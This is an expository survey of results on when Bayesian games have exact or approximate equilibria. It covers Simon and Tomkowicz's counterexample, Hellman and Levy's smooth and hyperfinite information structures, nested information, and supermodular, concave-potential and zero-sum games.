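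Suppose types with total probability w have a clear preference but still play the worse action with probability above 0.05. Their player then loses at least 80 × 0.05 × w = 4w on average, so w is at most 1/4000 for each player.

Consider the red players at a tree with root label 0, and let g be the probability that Green plays 0 there. Red 1 is indifferent at g = 1/4 and Red 2 at g = 3/4. If g is at least 1/2, Red 1 gets at least 150 from playing 0 and at most 50 from playing 1. If g is at most 1/2, the same numbers give Red 2 a clear preference for 1. So at least one red player has a clear preference at every tree, and both do if Green is nearly pure. The case of root label 1 is symmetric. Let c, r₁ and r₂ be the probabilities that Green, Red 1 and Red 2 mix. At most one red player per tree can lack a clear preference, and only where Green mixes, so

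r₁ + r₂ ≤ c + 2/4000.

Now let p and q be the probabilities with which Red 1 and Red 2 play 1 at the subtrees of x. From the table, Green's advantage from playing 0 instead of 1 is

- 1000(1 − 3p)(1 − 2q) if the root label is 0;
- −1000(1 − 2p)(2 − 3q) if the root label is 1.

Two trees that differ only in their root label, which Simon and Tomkowicz call twins, have the same p and q. Green can be indifferent at both twins only if p = 1/3 and q = 2/3, or if p = q = 1/2, and in either case both red players mix. If only one of them mixes, Green has a clear preference at one twin or the other. If neither mixes, Green has one at both. As the subtrees are independent, Green lacks a clear preference with probability at most

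r₁r₂ + ½[r₁(1 − r₂) + r₂(1 − r₁)] = ½(r₁ + r₂).

Adding the trees at which Green mixes despite a clear preference gives c ≤ 1/4000 + ½(r₁ + r₂). With the bound on r₁ + r₂, this gives c ≤ 0.001. Simon and Tomkowicz use a slightly looser count to show that Green mixes with probability below 0.0016, which is enough for the rest of the proof.

The parity rule can fail at x only if Green mixes at one of the two subtrees, a red player there does not copy a nearly pure Green, or Green does not best-reply at x. These cases have a total probability of at most 2 × 0.0016 + 3/4000, just under 0.004.

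### More labels do not help to predict Green

Suppose someone knows a tree's labels down to depth n and wants to predict Green's action. The minority share is the fraction of trees with those labels on which Green takes the less common of two actions.

Assume for a moment that the parity rule holds everywhere. Let u be the minority share among the possible left subtrees, v the minority share among the possible right subtrees, and η the minority share among the whole trees. Green takes the less common action at the whole tree when exactly one of the subtrees has its own less common action. Therefore η = u(1 − v) + v(1 − u), or equivalently

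1 − 2η = (1 − 2u)(1 − 2v).

Since 1 − 2η measures how far the split is from even, imbalances multiply. When no labels are known, the split is exactly even because Green takes opposite actions at twins. It therefore stays even at every depth, so knowing more labels never helps.

In the approximate equilibrium, the parity rule can fail on up to 0.004 of the space. Let qₙ be the average minority share over all possible labellings down to depth n. The rule can fail at the tree itself or at its subtrees, and both together cost at most 0.008 on average:

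qₙ₊₁ ≥ 2qₙ − 2qₙ² − 0.008.

Simon and Tomkowicz show that q₀ is at least 0.48, and conclude that qₙ is at least 1/3 for every n. The recursion gives a stronger bound. Its right-hand side is 0.491 at qₙ = 0.48 and increases with qₙ up to 1/2, so the average minority share never falls below 0.48.

The second successor matters most here because it keeps errors from building up. With only one, qₙ₊₁ could be smaller than qₙ by the size of the errors at every step, until q reached zero. A second successor shrinks any imbalance from one depth to the next, since 2q − 2q² > q whenever 0 < q < 1/2, and this correction outweighs the new errors.

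If Green's strategy were measurable, qₙ would go to zero. The trees at which Green almost certainly plays 0 would form an event, which finitely many labels can approximate, just as finitely many signs could in Hellman's game. So for large n, Green would take nearly the same action on almost all trees that share their labels down to depth n. But qₙ stays above 1/3, so no such profile exists.

### How large the unavoidable gain is

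The game has no ex ante ε-equilibrium for ε up to 1/1000, and so no interim one, because every interim ε-equilibrium is also an ex ante one. But Green's payoffs go up to 2000, so 1/1000 is only one two-millionth of the largest. The published bound is not the best possible, because the same recursion still works at ε = 0.02 with the tighter count above, which gives c ≤ ε for general ε.

A crude upper limit is also easy to find. If all three players toss fair coins at every tree, Green is indifferent, since p = q = 1/2 makes both of its expressions zero. Each red type earns 100 and could earn 150 by always playing the action with the higher payoff, so the coin tosses are an interim 50-equilibrium. The smallest ε for which an approximate equilibrium exists is therefore between 0.02 and 50, and the proof does not narrow this range. It does show that no measurable profile can push the gain from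 deviating to zero, but not whether that gain is large enough to matter in practice.

### Equilibria without an equilibrium payoff

The game does have equilibria in non-measurable strategies. To construct one, we start with any tree and choose Green's action there freely. We then choose an action for its left subtree, and the parity rule determines the action for its right subtree. Repeating this assigns an action to every subtree within the first tree. These actions cannot conflict if the subtrees are all different, which is true with probability one. The rule also determines the action at any larger tree whose two subtrees already have actions. Simon and Tomkowicz use the axiom of choice to extend the assignment to almost all trees. If the red players copy Green, every type involved plays a best reply.

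Pure actions may be impossible on a set of trees with probability zero. Suppose x has root label 0, left subtree y and right subtree x itself, while y has root label 1 and both subtrees equal to x. The parity rule requires a(y) = 2a(x) + 1, which is odd, so Green plays 1 at y. The rule at x then requires a(x) = a(x) + 1, which is impossible. Some players therefore have to randomise at such trees, and Simon's existence theorem for countable games provides the mixed actions.

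In this game we cannot look for equilibria one component at a time, as we can in Hellman's game, because the whole state space is a single common knowledge component. At a red state with tree x, Red 1 considers possible every green state whose left subtree is x, whatever its right subtree. At a green state with right subtree z, Red 2 considers possible the red state with tree z. So two steps lead from any red state to any other.

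If a game has ex ante ε-equilibria for every positive ε, the players' average payoffs in them are bounded, so they converge along some sequence of ε going to zero. Simon and Tomkowicz call the limit an equilibrium payoff. Hellman's game has one even though it has no measurable equilibrium. In the truncated profiles, the four combinations of first sign and successor's action are equally likely at every level below the cut, and the active player earns 1, 0.3, 1 or 0.7, which averages 0.75. E is active with probability 1/3 and O with probability 2/3. As the cut moves up, E's average payoff, after tripling, tends to 0.75 and O's to 1.5.

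The three-player game has no equilibrium payoff in this sense, because it has no approximate equilibria from which to take a limit. Its non-measurable equilibria do not provide one either. Where the parity rule holds, Green receives either 1000 or 2000. If the root label is 0, it receives 2000 exactly when Red 1 plays 1, and if the label is 1, exactly when Red 2 plays 0. Green's average payoff would depend on how often it receives 2000, but this frequency is undefined for non-measurable strategies. Green therefore has an expected payoff only after it learns its type.

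### A consequence for ordinary strategic games

The result also answers a question about games without private information. Levy pointed out in 2020 that any Bayesian game with finitely many actions becomes an ordinary strategic game if we treat each player's whole measurable strategy as a single choice. Under weak convergence, these choices form a compact convex set. An ex ante ε-equilibrium of the Bayesian game is then an ε-equilibrium of the strategic game.

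The payoffs of this strategic game are separately continuous, meaning continuous in each player's choice when the other choices stay fixed. They can still jump when two choices vary together, as they did with the digit strategies.

If a two-player zero-sum game has separately continuous payoffs, Sion's 1958 minmax theorem guarantees that it has a value and that both players have optimal strategies. The theorem does not apply to Sion and Wolfe's game because its payoffs jump even when only one player changes their choice. Outside zero-sum games, Vieille showed in 1996 that a two-player game with separately continuous payoffs, in which each player chooses a number between 0 and 1, can lack an exact equilibrium even in mixed strategies. Whether approximate equilibria always exist remained open until Levy observed that the three-player game of Simon and Tomkowicz is a counterexample.

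Levy also proved that a counterexample needs at least two players whose payoffs jump when several choices vary together. Suppose the players choose from compact metric sets and all but one have jointly continuous payoffs, meaning continuous in all choices at once. Each of these players can then replace its choices with a finite list that contains, for every original choice, one whose payoff is within ε whatever the others do. Only the last player still has infinitely many choices, and its payoff is continuous in its own choice, so all payoffs in the restricted game are jointly continuous and a mixed equilibrium exists. If the players use this equilibrium in the original game, the last player still has no profitable deviation, and the others can gain at most ε. Vieille's game has approximate equilibria because one of its players has a jointly continuous payoff.

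In the three-player game, every player's payoff can change discontinuously. Levy left open whether two players are enough for a counterexample among strategic games with separately continuous payoffs. Simon and Tomkowicz had already conjectured that two are enough for a Bayesian game. *A Continuous Paradoxical Colouring Rule Using Group Action* (2021) later described a two-player game for the same purpose, in which every information set contains only 20 states.

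## Which feature of common knowledge decides whether an equilibrium exists?

If every information set is countable, so is every common knowledge component, and by Simon's theorem the game restricted to any one component has an equilibrium. An equilibrium of the whole game must combine one such equilibrium from each component into a measurable strategy. Because there are uncountably many components, this may be impossible, depending on how the components lie in the state space.

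### Translations and rotations

Suppose the states are the real numbers, and two states belong to the same component if they differ by an integer. The component of 0.3 is {…, −0.7, 0.3, 1.3, 2.3, …}. The interval [0, 1) contains exactly one state from each component, and a state's fractional part identifies its component.

A structure is smooth if some measurable function ψ labels its components, so that ψ(x) = ψ(y) exactly when x and y lie in the same component. When components are countable, this is equivalent to having a measurable set that contains exactly one state from each. Hellman and Levy (2017) state the same condition using the common knowledge σ-algebra, which consists of all events that are unions of components. The structure is smooth if this σ-algebra is separable, meaning that countably many events generate it. Knowing which of these events contain a state identifies its component.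 Structures with only finite components are always smooth, because a measurable rule can pick the first state of each component in some fixed ordering.

Let the states be the points of a circle of circumference 1, and fix an irrational number α. Two points belong to the same component if you can get from one to the other in steps of length α, forwards or backwards. Each component is an endless chain that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. As with the chains in Simon's game, no measurable set can contain exactly one point of each component, so the structure is not smooth. The rotations of such a set by multiples of α would divide the circle into infinitely many disjoint sets of equal length, and their lengths could not add up to 1.

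It is still hyperfinite, which *Structurable equivalence relations* (2016) defines as being the increasing union of a sequence of finite structures. To obtain the sequence, we can cut every chain wherever it enters the arc [0, 1/n). Each chain returns to this arc again and again in both directions, so all the pieces are finite. As n grows, the arc shrinks, cuts disappear and neighbouring pieces merge, until any two points of a chain lie in the same piece. (The chain through 0 always keeps one cut, but we can treat that single chain separately.)

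### How players' information combines

In an example from Hellman and Levy, the state is a sum of money ω with a normal distribution, which may be positive or negative. Player 1 learns |ω| and player 2 learns |ω + 1|. Player 1 therefore cannot distinguish ω from −ω, and player 2 cannot distinguish ω from −2 − ω. Applying one confusion after the other shifts ω by 2, so the component of x consists of all numbers x + 2n and −x + 2n, where n is an integer. The interval [0, 1] contains exactly one state from each component, so the structure is smooth. (The article gives the components as ±x + n and the interval as [0, 1/2], which would be right if player 2 learned |ω + 1/2|.)

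Adding a third player can destroy smoothness. Suppose player 3 knows the sum only up to a power of two, so that x, 2x, 4x, x/2 and so on all look the same. This adapts another of Hellman and Levy's examples. Player 3's own information is smooth, since the numbers from 1 up to 2, their negatives and zero include one state from each of its information sets. But the component of x now contains 2x, so it also contains 2x + 2 and half of that, x + 1. With k doublings and halvings instead of one, the shift is 2/2ᵏ. A label for the components would therefore have to stay the same under arbitrarily small shifts, and a measurable function with this property is constant almost everywhere, so it could not distinguish the components.

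Smoothness thus depends on the players' information taken together. Hellman and Levy prove that a player's own information is separable if the player, whatever their type, considers only countably many states possible, so checking the players one by one cannot reveal a failure of smoothness.

They also give a condition that is easier to check. The structure is smooth if the states within each component are separated by some positive minimum distance, which may differ between components. This is because we can then pick one state from each component using a countable list of balls that includes arbitrarily small ones around every state. For each component, we pick the state in the first ball on the list that contains exactly one of that component's states. The condition holds for the first two players above, but not for the chains on the circle, whose points lie arbitrarily close together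 all around it.

### Smooth structures always have equilibria

Hellman and Levy's main theorem of 2017 has two parts. The first is that a game on a smooth structure has a measurable interim equilibrium, provided that there are finitely many players and actions, payoffs are bounded and each type considers only finitely or countably many states possible. If all components are infinite, the proof runs as follows:

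1. Smoothness allows a measurable rule to number the states in every component as 1, 2, 3, ….
2. The beliefs and payoffs on a component then describe a game on the set {1, 2, 3, …}, which is a point in the space of all such games.
3. Every game in this space has a non-empty compact set of equilibria, and a selection theorem by Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski provides a measurable rule that picks one for each game.
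4. Translating the chosen equilibrium back from the numbers to the states gives each player a measurable strategy.

Finite components work in the same way, after sorting them by size.

Only the first step requires smoothness. On a non-smooth structure, a measurable rule can still number the states of a component starting from any one of them, but different starting states will produce different numberings. The selection rule may then pick different equilibria for the same component. In Hellman's game, for example, suppose the rule selects the pure equilibrium in which U is played at state number one. Some starting states would then lead to one of the component's two pure equilibria, and others to its mirror image.

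If each component has only one equilibrium, the numbering makes no difference, and we can read off each state's action from the numbering that starts there. The game therefore has a measurable equilibrium whether or not the structure is smooth. A non-smooth structure lacks a measurable way of choosing among several equilibria.

It is enough to choose suitable equilibria on almost every component, because with a common prior Mertens's repair can handle the rest. Levy (2024) returns to the general problem of combining equilibria on components into an equilibrium of the whole game in *Bayesian equilibrium: From local to global*.

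The theorem mostly applies where Milgrom and Weber's does not. Suppose the second player's types have a continuous distribution, but each type of the first player considers only countably many of them possible. The first player is certain that the true type is among these, yet the product of the marginals gives them probability zero, so absolute continuity of information fails. The structure may still be smooth. Conversely, Hellman and Levy describe players who measure a number in [0, 1] with finite accuracy and learn only an interval with rational endpoints. Such an interval contains a continuum of states, so their own theorem doesn't apply. But each player has only countably many information sets, so information is absolutely continuous and Milgrom and Weber's theorem gives an equilibrium.

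### Every non-smooth structure supports a bad game

The second part of the theorem is a converse. For every non-smooth structure that finitely many players with finite information sets can generate, some game on that structure has a common prior but no measurable interim ε-equilibrium for small ε.

Hellman and Levy embed Hellman's game in every non-smooth structure with countable components. The game's own structure is hyperfinite, and two results from descriptive set theory, which classifies measurable sets and relations by their complexity, imply that each of these non-smooth structures contains a copy of every hyperfinite one. E and O have the same information, beliefs and payoffs inside the copy as in Hellman's game, and they know the state exactly outside it. Further players, who always receive zero, have information that links the states into the required components. The common prior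 puts all its probability on the copy, so a measurable approximate equilibrium would give one for Hellman's game, which has none.

The theorist can choose the players, beliefs and payoffs in this construction, so the theorem does not imply that a particular game on a non-smooth structure lacks an equilibrium. For example, if every player receives 1 for playing Left and 0 for playing Right, always playing Left is an equilibrium on any structure. In the introduction to their 2021 article, Hellman and Levy first claim that every game on a hyperfinite but non-smooth structure lacks an approximate interim equilibrium, but later correctly state that such games may lack one. They make a claim similar to the first in their closing section.

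The restriction to structures that finitely many players can generate excludes some cases. The "cost" of a structure is half the average number of links per state in the sparsest network that connects each component. A player with finite information sets adds at most 1 to this cost, so finitely many such players can generate only structures with finite cost. Hellman and Levy give an example with infinite cost, built from a group with infinitely many independent generators.

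### Priors and bets that exist only at one stage

Non-smooth structures also cause problems before anyone chooses an action. Hellman and Levy adapt an example by Lehrer and Samet in which the state is a point on one of four line segments in the plane. Player 1 knows its horizontal coordinate and player 2 knows its vertical one. Each information set contains two states, which the player considers equally likely, and the uniform distribution over the four segments is a common prior. One segment includes an irrational shift, so almost every component is an endless chain …, ω₋₁, ω₀, ω₁, ω₂, …, along which players 1 and 2 alternate in being unable to tell neighbouring states apart.

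No single chain has its own common prior. Each player considers the two states it considers possible equally likely, so a common prior would have to give neighbouring states the same probability. All the states in the chain would then have the same probability, and because there are infinitely many of them, the probabilities could not add up to 1.

The players can also find a bet on each chain that both expect to win. Let the stakes rise along the chain as …, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 3/2, 7/4, …, without ever reaching 2. Player 1 wins the stake from player 2 at even-numbered states and loses it at odd-numbered ones. If the numbering is such that player 1 confuses ω₁ with ω₂, and ω₋₁ with ω₀, the larger stake in each of its information sets is always at the even-numbered state. Player 2 confuses ω₀ with ω₁, so for this player the larger stake is always at the odd-numbered state. Each player therefore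 expects a gain at every state, although one player's gain is the other's loss. (In the article's formula, the stakes to the left of ω₀ are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. They rise again from ω₋₁ outwards, which would make both players expect losses on most of that side.)

No measurable bet can do this over the whole state space, because averaging each player's expected gains with the common prior would give two positive numbers that must add up to zero. So no bet is acceptable before the players learn anything, but one is on almost every component. This example refutes Heifetz's 2006 conjecture that players would agree about betting at both stages even if common priors did not exist on single components.

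Smoothness removes both anomalies. Hellman and Levy prove that, for a type space with a common prior, almost every component has a common prior of its own exactly when the structure is smooth outside a set of probability zero. If there is a label, conditioning the original prior on it gives a prior for each component. In the other direction, a component can have at most one common prior, and different components have different ones, so this prior can serve as the label. By the averaging argument, a component with a common prior has no acceptable bet. On the non-smooth structures covered by the converse above, there are always beliefs with a common prior for which almost every component has an acceptable bet.

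### Hyperfinite structures and rare mistakes

Hyperfinite structures guarantee only approximate equilibria. In their 2021 article, Hellman and Levy prove that if each type considers only countably many states possible, every game on a hyperfinite structure has an ex ante ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. Each player must have a prior, but the players need not share the same one.

The proof treats every type as a separate player and links two types if they can occur at the same state. A type's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. Suppose first that every type has finitely many neighbours. Hyperfiniteness lets us divide the types into finite pieces at each stage n, so that the pieces grow with n and any two types in the same component eventually share a piece. A type is settled at stage n if all its neighbours are in its own piece. Since each type has finitely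 many neighbours, it is settled from some stage on, so the probability of the unsettled types goes to zero as n grows.

We can choose a stage at which this probability is small and fix the actions of the unsettled types arbitrarily. The settled types then form finite groups that do not affect one another. Because the groups are finite, the structure is smooth, so a measurable rule can choose an equilibrium for all of them at once. Only the unsettled types may be making mistakes. Cutting off Hellman's game at level 10 is an example, where the unsettled types are those above that level.

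This argument gives a strong ex ante ε-equilibrium, which Hellman and Levy define as a profile in which, for each player, all types play exact best replies except on a set of states with probability below ε. If payoffs lie between −M and M, no type can gain more than 2M by deviating, so a strong ex ante ε-equilibrium is also an ordinary ex ante 2Mε-equilibrium. The converse does not hold, because a small average loss could come from tiny mistakes by every type.

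Hellman and Levy prove the strong version only when each type considers finitely many states possible. If a type has infinitely many neighbours, some of them might lie outside its piece at every stage, so the type would never be settled. For such types, they change the payoffs slightly so that each type's payoff depends on only finitely many neighbours. An exact best reply in the changed game may be only an approximate one in the original, which is enough for the ordinary version but not for the strong one. They leave open whether the strong version also holds for types with countably infinite support.

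### Beyond hyperfinite structures

The next class in the hierarchy is the treeable structures, in which a measurable rule can link the states of each component into a network without loops. Every hyperfinite structure is treeable, since its infinite components can be arranged as chains, but some treeable structures branch too much to be hyperfinite. In 2021, Hellman and Levy did not know whether a game with countable information sets could lack ex ante ε-equilibria, but they conjectured that every treeable structure that is not hyperfinite supports such a game. This would parallel their 2017 converse, with "hyperfinite" in place of "smooth" and "ex ante" in place of "interim".

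The three-player game of Simon and Tomkowicz lacks ex ante ε-equilibria, but it cannot settle the question because its state space is one uncountable component. The preprint of their article, *A Bayesian Game without epsilon equilibria* (2017), asks a closely related question about "ergodic" games, a class that includes Simon's and Hellman's examples. Simon and Tomkowicz expected that such a game could lack ex ante ε-equilibria and that a non-amenable group could supply the information structure.

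Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *Paradoxical decompositions and finitary rules*, studied "colouring rules", which determine what is allowed at each point from the choices at finitely many other points. One of their rules shows why branching might prevent even approximate solutions. Each point has four neighbours in an endless tree and sends one arrow, and a coin toss determines which two neighbours it may send the arrow to. A point tries to avoid neighbours that already receive an arrow from elsewhere. If almost every point follows the rule, almost no point receives more than one arrow. But with probability 1/16, all four neighbours of a point have to send their arrows elsewhere, and the point receives none. The average number of arrows received is then at most 15/16, but in a measurable solution it would have to equal the average number sent, which is 1.

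The rule has non-measurable solutions. We can pick a root in each tree and make every arrow point away from it, because at most one of a point's two options leads towards the root. No point then receives more than one arrow.

Extending this argument to games is harder because it requires mixed actions, which let points divide their arrows in many ways. *A Continuous Paradoxical Colouring Rule Using Group Action*, by Batu, Simon and Tomkowicz, gives each point ten neighbours, of which it may send to five. Each point divides a total weight of 1 among these five. A receiving point has a "pain" level, which is 0 if it receives less than 1 + 1/2048, 1 if it receives more, and anything from 0 to 1 if it receives exactly that weight. A point may send weight only in the directions where the weight sent times the receiver's pain level is smallest.

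Batu, Simon and Tomkowicz show that positive pain would have to keep rising on average along an infinite chain of points. Pain has an upper limit, so almost no point can have positive pain. Almost every point therefore receives at most 1 + 1/2048, and one point in 1024 has no neighbour that can send it anything. The average weight received is then at most (1 − 1/1024)(1 + 1/2048), or about 0.9995, while every point sends exactly 1. They also prove that no measurable solution exists even if points may deviate slightly from the rule, as long as the average (ex ante) gain from choosing better is small enough.

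The transformations connecting the points are one-to-one, which made the proof harder. In earlier examples, uncountably many points could share a successor, which helped show that hardly anyone randomises. But one-to-one transformations keep the components countable, as Hellman and Levy's question requires. The components here are trees and the underlying group is non-amenable, so the structure is treeable but not hyperfinite.

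If the two-player game that accompanies this rule also has no approximate solutions, it is the example Hellman and Levy were looking for, since its information sets are finite. Their conjecture is broader, because it covers every treeable structure that is not hyperfinite, and this game uses only one. No proof or refutation of the conjecture appears to have been published by October 2026.

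## Which games have an equilibrium even when players share continuous signals?

Hellman and Levy's theorem for smooth structures covers some games with shared continuous signals, but only if each type considers at most countably many states possible. Several other theorems need neither that assumption nor absolute continuity of information. One of them restricts only who knows what and allows any bounded payoffs. The others hold for every information structure but restrict the payoffs.

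### Players ordered by what they know

Information is nested if the players can be ordered so that each knows the types of all who come after. Formally, for every i < n there is a function κᵢ such that tᵢ₊₁ = κᵢ(tᵢ) with probability one. For instance, a firm's managers know more about its finances than large investors do, and large investors know more than small ones. Two players with the same information can be placed in either order, so information is nested when everyone sees the same continuous signal, although it is not absolutely continuous. If two players have independent continuous types, information is absolutely continuous but not nested.

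Jacobovic and colleagues prove that every game with nested information has an exact interim equilibrium if it has finitely many players and actions, bounded payoffs and the usual type spaces (complete, separable metric spaces). They trace the two-player case to Stinchcombe and White (1992). For three players, the question was open even when two of them know everything and the third knows nothing. In the 2024 version of their paper, Jacobovic and colleagues had proved only that approximate equilibria exist.

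Nesting stops the endless chain of reasoning in the counterexamples. If player 1 knows player 2's type, player 2 has to think about what player 1 believes, but player 1 already knows what player 2 believes. With n players, the first n levels of beliefs about beliefs determine all the rest. The least informed player's type also identifies the common knowledge component, so nobody has to pick a starting state from each component. However, a component can still contain a continuum of states, and no earlier theorem guaranteed an equilibrium even on a single component.

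### Rounding beliefs

The first half of the proof constructs approximate equilibria. We round the payoffs so that only finitely many payoff tables are possible. Player 1's belief about the table is then a finite list of probabilities, which we round to the nearest of finitely many chosen lists. Player 2's belief about the table and player 1's rounded belief is also a finite list, which we round in the same way, and so on up to player n.

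Each player now acts only on its own rounded belief and the rounded beliefs of all later players, which it can work out because information is nested. This leaves finitely many types, so Harsanyi's theorem provides an equilibrium. Suppose payoffs lie between −M and M, there are K combinations of actions, and rounding changes each belief by less than δ in total. Then no type in the original game can gain more than δMK by deviating from this equilibrium, apart from the error due to rounding the payoffs. For example, if three players have two actions each and M = 1, setting δ = 0.00125 keeps this gain below 0.01.

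Without nesting, the procedure would not end, because player 1 would also need a rounded belief about player 2's rounded belief, player 2 would need one about that, and so on.

### Keeping players coordinated in the limit

The second half lets the errors go to zero, and the problem with digit strategies arises again. The following game adapts one that Jacobovic and colleagues use. Players 1 and 2 both see t, uniform on [0, 1], and player 3 sees nothing. Players 1 and 2 each choose Left or Right and receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Player 3 chooses between two bets. The first pays 1 if players 1 and 2 match, and the second pays 1.5 if player 1 plays Left.

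If players 1 and 2 follow the nth binary digit of t, the first bet yields 1 and the second 0.75, so player 3 takes the first. This is an equilibrium for every n. In the weak limit, players 1 and 2 toss independent coins. The first bet then yields 0.5 and the second still yields 0.75, so player 3 would switch to the second.

The proof therefore constructs a different limit, starting with the least informed player:

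1. Choose a limit of player 3's actions, here the first bet, and record the limits of what the two bets yield, 1 and 0.75.
2. At each t, list the limits that the actions of players 1 and 2 can have along some subsequence. For almost every t these are (Left, Left) and (Right, Right), since both digits occur infinitely often. A pair of coin tosses is not on the list.
3. Choose one of these pairs at each t by a measurable rule, so that on average the bets again yield 1 and 0.75. The rule must choose (Left, Left) with probability 1/2, for example whenever t < 1/2.

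The result is an exact equilibrium. The recorded payoffs are needed because a rule that chose (Left, Left) at every t would raise the second bet to 1.5, and player 3 would switch. This game has simpler equilibria, such as players 1 and 2 always playing Right, but the construction also works when payoffs vary with t. A known theorem guarantees that step 3 is always possible. If the averages of a sequence of functions converge, some measurable choice among their pointwise limits has the limiting average.

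The next case adds a fourth player with no private information and lets player 3 see part of the information in t. For each type of player 3, the proof uses nine numbers: the probability of one of player 3's two actions, and the expected payoffs of players 3 and 4 for each of the four combinations of their actions. The choices for players 1 and 2 must reproduce these numbers for a continuum of player 3's types at once, and must combine into measurable strategies. Such choices exist by a theorem that Mertens proved in 1987 and that game theorists had already used for stochastic games.

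### How easily nesting fails

Hellman's game is not nested, because neither player knows the other's type. Only O can tell the state (2; +, −, +, …) from its two predecessors at level 1, since O knows the state exactly at level 1, and only E can tell it from (2; −, −, +, …). Simon's three-player game is not nested either, because Player One confuses each state with different neighbours than the other two players do.

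Jacobovic and colleagues extend their theorem to players with different priors, as long as all of them are certain of the nesting. They also show that ex ante ε-equilibria exist for every positive ε if action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous in actions. The order may also be a tree, as in an organisation where each manager knows the types of everyone below, provided that each player's payoff depends only on the players above and below it. The extension to trees would be false without this restriction, because adding a player at the top who knows everything and has only one action makes any game tree-like, including the counterexamples.

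Information is no longer nested if a less informed player makes even one private observation. In Stinchcombe's example, competing firms share information about demand but each knows its own costs, so their information is neither nested nor absolutely continuous. For games like this, we can look for an equilibrium by using the payoffs instead.

### When players want to move in the same direction

In a supermodular game, actions are ordered, and a player's gain from choosing a higher action never falls when the others choose higher ones. For example, two firms may each want to adopt a technology only if the other does. According to Jacobovic and colleagues, Vives's 1990 existence theorem for such games requires neither independent types nor absolute continuity.

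One way to find an equilibrium is to start every type at its highest action and, in each round, switch every type to its highest best reply to the previous round's actions. The first switch cannot raise any type's action, so in the next round every type faces actions no higher than before, and its highest best reply falls or stays the same. The same holds in every later round, so each type's action converges. The limit is measurable because pointwise limits of measurable functions are measurable. Convergence type by type also prevents the jump that the digit strategies caused, so if payoffs are continuous in actions, the limit is an equilibrium. It is the greatest equilibrium, and starting from the lowest actions and using lowest best replies gives the least.

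This works even on the information structure of Hellman's game. In a modified version, types with first sign +1 keep their payoffs, so they prefer U if the type at the successor plays U with probability above 0.3, but types with first sign −1 always prefer D. If everyone starts at U, types with first sign −1 switch to D in the first round. In the second round, types whose second sign is −1 also switch, because their successors have switched. After k rounds, only types whose first k signs are all +1 still play U, and their share at each level is 1/2ᵏ. In the limit, all types play D except those whose signs are all +1, which have probability zero.

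In the original game, types with first sign −1 want to do the opposite of their successor, so the best replies do not all move in the same direction. No measurable way of swapping the names of the actions at some types makes every type want to match its successor. To see why, let c(n, x) be −1 where we swap the names and +1 where we do not. Every type then wants to match its successor only if c(n, x) = x₀ · c(n + 1, Sx). A pure equilibrium would have to satisfy the same equation, and we already know that no measurable rule does.

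Van Zandt (2010), in *Interim Bayesian Nash equilibrium on universal type spaces for supermodular games*, proves that supermodular games have a greatest and a least equilibrium, even without a common prior. Every type plays a best reply in these equilibria, not just almost every type. Van Zandt and Vives, in *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, show that players' actions in these two equilibria also rise with their types under two further conditions, which existence does not require. A player's gain from a higher action must rise with everyone's types, and players with higher types must expect others' types to be higher.

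### Cournot competition and concave potentials

Firms that choose quantities usually want to produce less when their rivals produce more. With two firms, we can reverse the order of one firm's actions and obtain a supermodular game. This fails with three firms, because two of them always have their actions in the same order. Einy and Haimanko (2019) prove in *Equilibrium Existence in Games With a Concave Bayesian Potential* that an equilibrium exists for any number of firms if demand is linear.

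A Bayesian potential is a single function of the state and the actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. In a Cournot duopoly with outputs a₁ and a₂, price A − a₁ − a₂ and unit costs c₁ and c₂, firm 1's profit is (A − a₁ − a₂)a₁ − c₁a₁. A potential is

p = A(a₁ + a₂) − a₁² − a₂² − a₁a₂ − c₁a₁ − c₂a₂.

Subtracting firm 1's profit from p leaves Aa₂ − a₂² − c₂a₂, which does not depend on a₁. Likewise, subtracting firm 2's profit leaves an expression that does not depend on a₂. If a pair of strategies maximises the expected value of p, neither firm can raise its expected profit by deviating, so the pair is an equilibrium.

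Such a maximum might not exist if the expected potential could drop suddenly in a weak limit. Concavity prevents such drops because weak limits average actions over nearby types, and a concave function's value at an average is at least the average of its values. The expected potential can therefore jump up but not down in a weak limit, so it attains its maximum on the compact set of strategies. In the matching game of the earlier section, the common payoff is a potential, but it could fall from 1 to 1/2 because it is not concave in the players' mixed actions.

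Einy and Haimanko's theorem requires compact, convex action sets and an integrable bound on the potential, and it gives a pure-strategy equilibrium. The proof does not depend on what the players know. Even without concavity, if the potential is bounded, any profile whose expected potential is within ε of the supremum is an ex ante ε-equilibrium, because no deviation can raise the expected potential by more than ε.

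Suppose both firms observe A, which is uniform on [10, 12], and each also knows its own cost, drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 2]. Firm i's best output is half of A − cᵢ minus the rival's expected output. Averaging over costs gives an expected output of (A − 1)/3, and substituting this back gives

aᵢ = A/3 + 1/6 − cᵢ/2.

This is an equilibrium, although information is neither absolutely continuous nor nested.

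The two firms would still have an equilibrium with the information structure of Hellman's game. When the rival's expected output changes, a firm's best output changes by at most half as much, so the influence of distant states fades along the chain, which it never does in Hellman's game. With three or more firms, the combined response to a change by all rivals need not be smaller than the change itself, but the potential argument still works.

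The theorem also covers convex costs, differentiated products and price competition with linear demand. Another of Einy and Haimanko's examples is a network in which each player's activity harms the players they are linked to. If φ measures this harm relative to a player's own diminishing returns, the game between two linked players has a concave potential for φ up to 1. When one player is linked to four others who have no links among themselves, the game has a concave potential only for φ up to 1/2.

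### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose both players see t, and player 2 pays player 1 one unit if their actions match and receives one unit if they do not. If both follow the nth digit of t, player 1 receives 1 for every n but 0 in the weak limit. This jump does not rule out an equilibrium, because player 2 has no reason to follow the same digit. The relevant quantity is the payoff a strategy guarantees player 1 whatever player 2 does. Each digit strategy guarantees only −1, since player 2 can choose the opposite action, while tossing a fair coin guarantees 0 on average.

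More generally, a strategy's guarantee is its lowest expected payoff over all the opponent's strategies. Expected payoffs are continuous in each player's strategy separately, so the guarantee can jump up but not down in a weak limit. By Sion's minmax theorem, both players then have optimal strategies, which are those with the highest guarantee, and these form an equilibrium.

Simon gave no reference for this result in the talk abstract. Mamer and Schilling published the theorem in *A Zero-Sum Game with Incomplete Information and Compact Action Spaces* (1986). According to Einy and Haimanko, the theorem requires payoffs to be continuous in each player's action separately and allows a general information structure.

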